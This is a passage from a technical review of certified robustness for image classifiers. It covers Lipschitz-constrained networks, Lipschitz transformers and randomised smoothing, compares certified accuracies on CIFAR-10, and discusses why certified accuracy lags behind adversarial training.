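At 2/255, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack was less than 3 points below its teacher's, and its robustness could be proved for nearly two thirds of the images. Melis and colleagues also report a certified accuracy of about zero for their teachers, but they tested only ten images per teacher.

Training a student to copy its teacher on clean images alone does not transfer the teacher's robustness. One such student had 81.32% accuracy on clean images but only 0.52% under AutoAttack at 8/255, where its teacher had 42.48%.

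### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Certified training proves that a network's label stays the same near particular images. A Lipschitz network has a bound on how fast its output can change, which gives a radius around any image within which the label stays the same. The bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, and training has to keep it small.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson did this in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced GloRo networks. They added an artificial class that stands for "not certified". If the network predicts class i, the extra class has the score

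max over j ≠ i of ( z_j + ε K_ij ),

where K_ij is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of z_i − z_j. The prediction is certified at radius ε if z_i is higher than this score.

The earlier image of a cat had logits of 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for ship, with constants of 40 for dog and 125 for ship. At ε = 8/255, dog contributes 5.25 and ship 4.92. Both are below cat's 6, so the label is safe. At ε = 0.045, ship contributes 6.63, so the extra class scores higher than cat. Training treats this as an error, which pushes the network towards larger margins or smaller constants.

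GloRo trains with global constants, whereas Huang and colleagues train with tighter local bounds in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021). They use intervals to find neurons whose output is constant throughout the ball, then delete the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices before computing the norms. Suppose a layer has one neuron that multiplies its input by 10 and another that multiplies its input by 1, and the first is off everywhere in the ball. The layer's global norm is 10, but its local norm is 1. Different images switch off different neurons, so the method must recompute the norms for each image.

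A third option is to make every layer 1-Lipschitz, so that the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds is 1 by construction. In the ℓ2 norm, orthogonal matrices are the natural choice because they preserve the length of every vector, so the product of norms can be a tight bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train such layers. A penalty on the distance from orthogonality is simple but leaves the weights only close to orthogonal. A parameterisation computes the weights from unrestricted numbers, for example as

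W = exp( θ − θᵀ ),

which is orthogonal for every square matrix θ. With two rows and columns, this formula produces exactly the rotations. The third way moves the weights along the set of orthogonal matrices at every update.

The loss also matters, because the logits of a 1-Lipschitz network cannot change by more than the distance between images, so training cannot produce large margins by scaling up the logits. Certifying an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 requires a margin above √2 × 36/255, or about 0.20. A common loss therefore subtracts a fixed amount from the correct logit and divides all the logits by a temperature before applying cross-entropy. *LiST* (2026) instead absorbs the temperature into the Lipschitz constant.

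*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the third way to train much larger networks. Each update is a small rotation, so the method can approximate the matrix exponential, which is slow to compute, with a few terms of a series. Once per epoch, it resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one. Ordinary convolutions do not preserve length. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves length only if it shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. They therefore replace convolutions with shifts, and ReLU with an absolute value on some of the channels.

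On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt with 256 million parameters has 85.0% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 73.2%, 58.8% and 43.3% at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. A 2021 network with orthogonal convolutions had 74.6% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 61.4%, 46.4% and 32.1% at the same radii. LipNeXt with 512 million parameters and additional synthetic training images reached 92.7% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8%.

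These results do not carry over to the usual ℓ∞ radius, which allows ℓ2 distances of up to 1.74. SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, is built for ℓ∞. Each neuron adds a bias to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them and forms a weighted sum. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the output never changes by more than the largest change to any input.

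### Transformers

Attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input, has no global Lipschitz constant. It multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its slope grows without limit. Skip connections cause a milder problem. Adding a 1-Lipschitz layer's input to its output can double the bound, so the bound could reach 4,096 after 12 layers.

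Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed both parts. They rescaled the attention scores and replaced each skip connection in a network of N layers with the average

((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x).

They also limited the norms of the weight matrices after every training step. A language model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of the next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unrestricted model. They matched the unrestricted model's accuracy only by raising the bound to 10²⁶⁴ and training on four times as much text.

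A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is valid but too large to be useful. It is probably also very loose, since the model's largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unrestricted model. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and returns the class that the network predicts most often. The guarantee covers only this smoothed classifier, and the underlying network can remain as fragile as before.

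The averaged output has a known Lipschitz constant because noisy copies of two nearby images overlap almost completely. Let h be 1 when the network votes for the leading class, −1 when it votes for a chosen rival, and 0 otherwise. The average of h is the gap between their vote shares, p₁ − p₂, and its gradient is the average of h(x + η) · η, divided by σ². Since h is never larger than 1 in size, the slope in any direction is at most the average absolute noise in that direction, σ√(2/π), divided by σ². The gap is therefore Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm with constant

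√( 2/(πσ²) ).

For σ = 1/8 the constant is 6.4, and for σ = 1/2 it is 1.6. More noise gives a smoother classifier but also hides more of the image.

Dividing the gap by this constant gives a safe radius. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, state a sharper formula, which takes into account that the slope shrinks as the vote becomes one-sided:

radius = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ),

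where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. With σ = 1/8 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the constant gives a radius of 0.125 and the sharper formula gives 0.160. Only the second is enough for 36/255.

Both formulas are exact theorems about the true vote shares, which nobody can compute for a deep network. A tester has to estimate the shares by sampling and replace p₁ with a lower confidence limit, so the certificate is probabilistic. If all 1,000 votes agree and the tester accepts a 0.1% chance of error, the limit is 0.993 and the radius at σ = 1/8 is at most 0.31. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the maximum radius rises to 0.48. At that error rate, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. Prach and Lampert use the shares from 1,000 samples directly, without a confidence limit, so their smoothing results are estimates of robustness and not certificates.

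The base network must classify noisy images well, which ordinary training does not ensure. The simplest remedy is to train on noisy images. Salman and colleagues combined smoothing with AT in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). Their attack uses PGD to lower the network's probability for the correct class, averaged over several noise samples. They then train the base network on noisy copies of the attacked image. This raised certified accuracy compared with training on noise alone, though the guarantee still comes entirely from the smoothing.

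### The cost on CIFAR-10

The next table compares networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, with accuracies in per cent. The first row is the modified TRADES network that holds the AutoAttack record. The figures for the AT teacher and CC-Dist come from De Palma, and the rest from Melis and colleagues.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, modified | 93.6 | 75.28 | none published |
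| AT teacher, seven layers | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 (500 images) |
| IBP | 48.51 | not given | 35.28 |
| CC-Dist | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 |
| AD-CERT | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 54.84 | not given | 40.39 |

The TRADES network is far larger than the others and was trained on 300 million synthetic images, so its lead does not measure the accuracy lost to obtain a guarantee. Compared with the AT teacher, which is a fairer baseline, certified networks with the same architecture lose about 23 points of clean accuracy and 5 points under AutoAttack.

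### Why certified accuracy lags behind

Loose bounds at test time explain very little of the gap between the certified networks and the AT teacher. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.85 points below its accuracy under AutoAttack, so a perfect verifier could certify at most another 85 of the 10,000 test images. The certified networks really are less accurate and less robust than the AT teacher, because the bounds used in training rule out networks that would be robust but hard to certify.

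Provable networks might not be expressive enough to represent a good classifier at all. Prach and Lampert tested this for 1-Lipschitz networks in the ℓ2 norm. After 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, one network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, even at a radius of 1. They also built a single architecture that reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, depending only on the loss. The architecture therefore does not limit these networks, at least with 50,000 training images.

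For ReLU networks and ℓ∞ perturbations, expressiveness is a more plausible cause. At 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 4.5 points higher than AD-CERT's, and ReLU networks trained with mixed losses or distillation still score close to those trained with plain IBP. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at this radius.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, attribute the limit on certified accuracy to the data. The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier could achieve, and it is above zero when the same image could belong to more than one class. A robust classifier must give the same label to every point in a ball around an image, which can increase the overlap between classes. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Zhang and Sun calculate that no classifier can exceed a certified accuracy of 67.49%.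 The best certified result above, 65.08%, is just below this limit.

The principle is sound, but the 67.49% limit is not credible. It depends on an estimate of how images are distributed in 3,072 dimensions, made by placing a smooth bump on each known image. The same paper estimates the Bayes error without perturbation at 3.1% or more, which would limit clean accuracy to 96.9%, yet the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. AT networks keep 72% to 73% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, and the unmodified TRADES record holder keeps 73.71% at four times that radius. Attack results only give upper limits on robust accuracy, so they don't formally contradict the 67.49% limit, but AutoAttack would have to miss many adversarial examples for it to hold.

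The best-supported reason why robust classification is hard in general is too little data. Prach and Lampert prove that a robust classifier can exist and still be almost impossible to learn. In their example, every input except the last is +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of these values. The last input is a tiny number whose sign indicates the label. An ordinary classifier uses that sign and is always right. A small perturbation erases the sign, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule, and the labels of some combinations provide no information about the others. With only 23 inputs, 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of the 4.2 million combinations, and on average no learning method gets a robust accuracy above 51%.

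CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, which left about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still classified about 85% of the test images correctly from what remained, but a robust classifier can't use such faint signals. In their experiments, doubling the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 points. Synthetic images also raised the certified accuracy of a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, from 43.3% to 54.9% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255.

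A shortage of data does not fully explain the gap between AT and certified training, because De Palma's AT teachers and certified students were trained on the same images, but it might still hurt certified training more. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters without synthetic images raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. When synthetic images were used, a further increase from 256 to 512 million parameters raised both.
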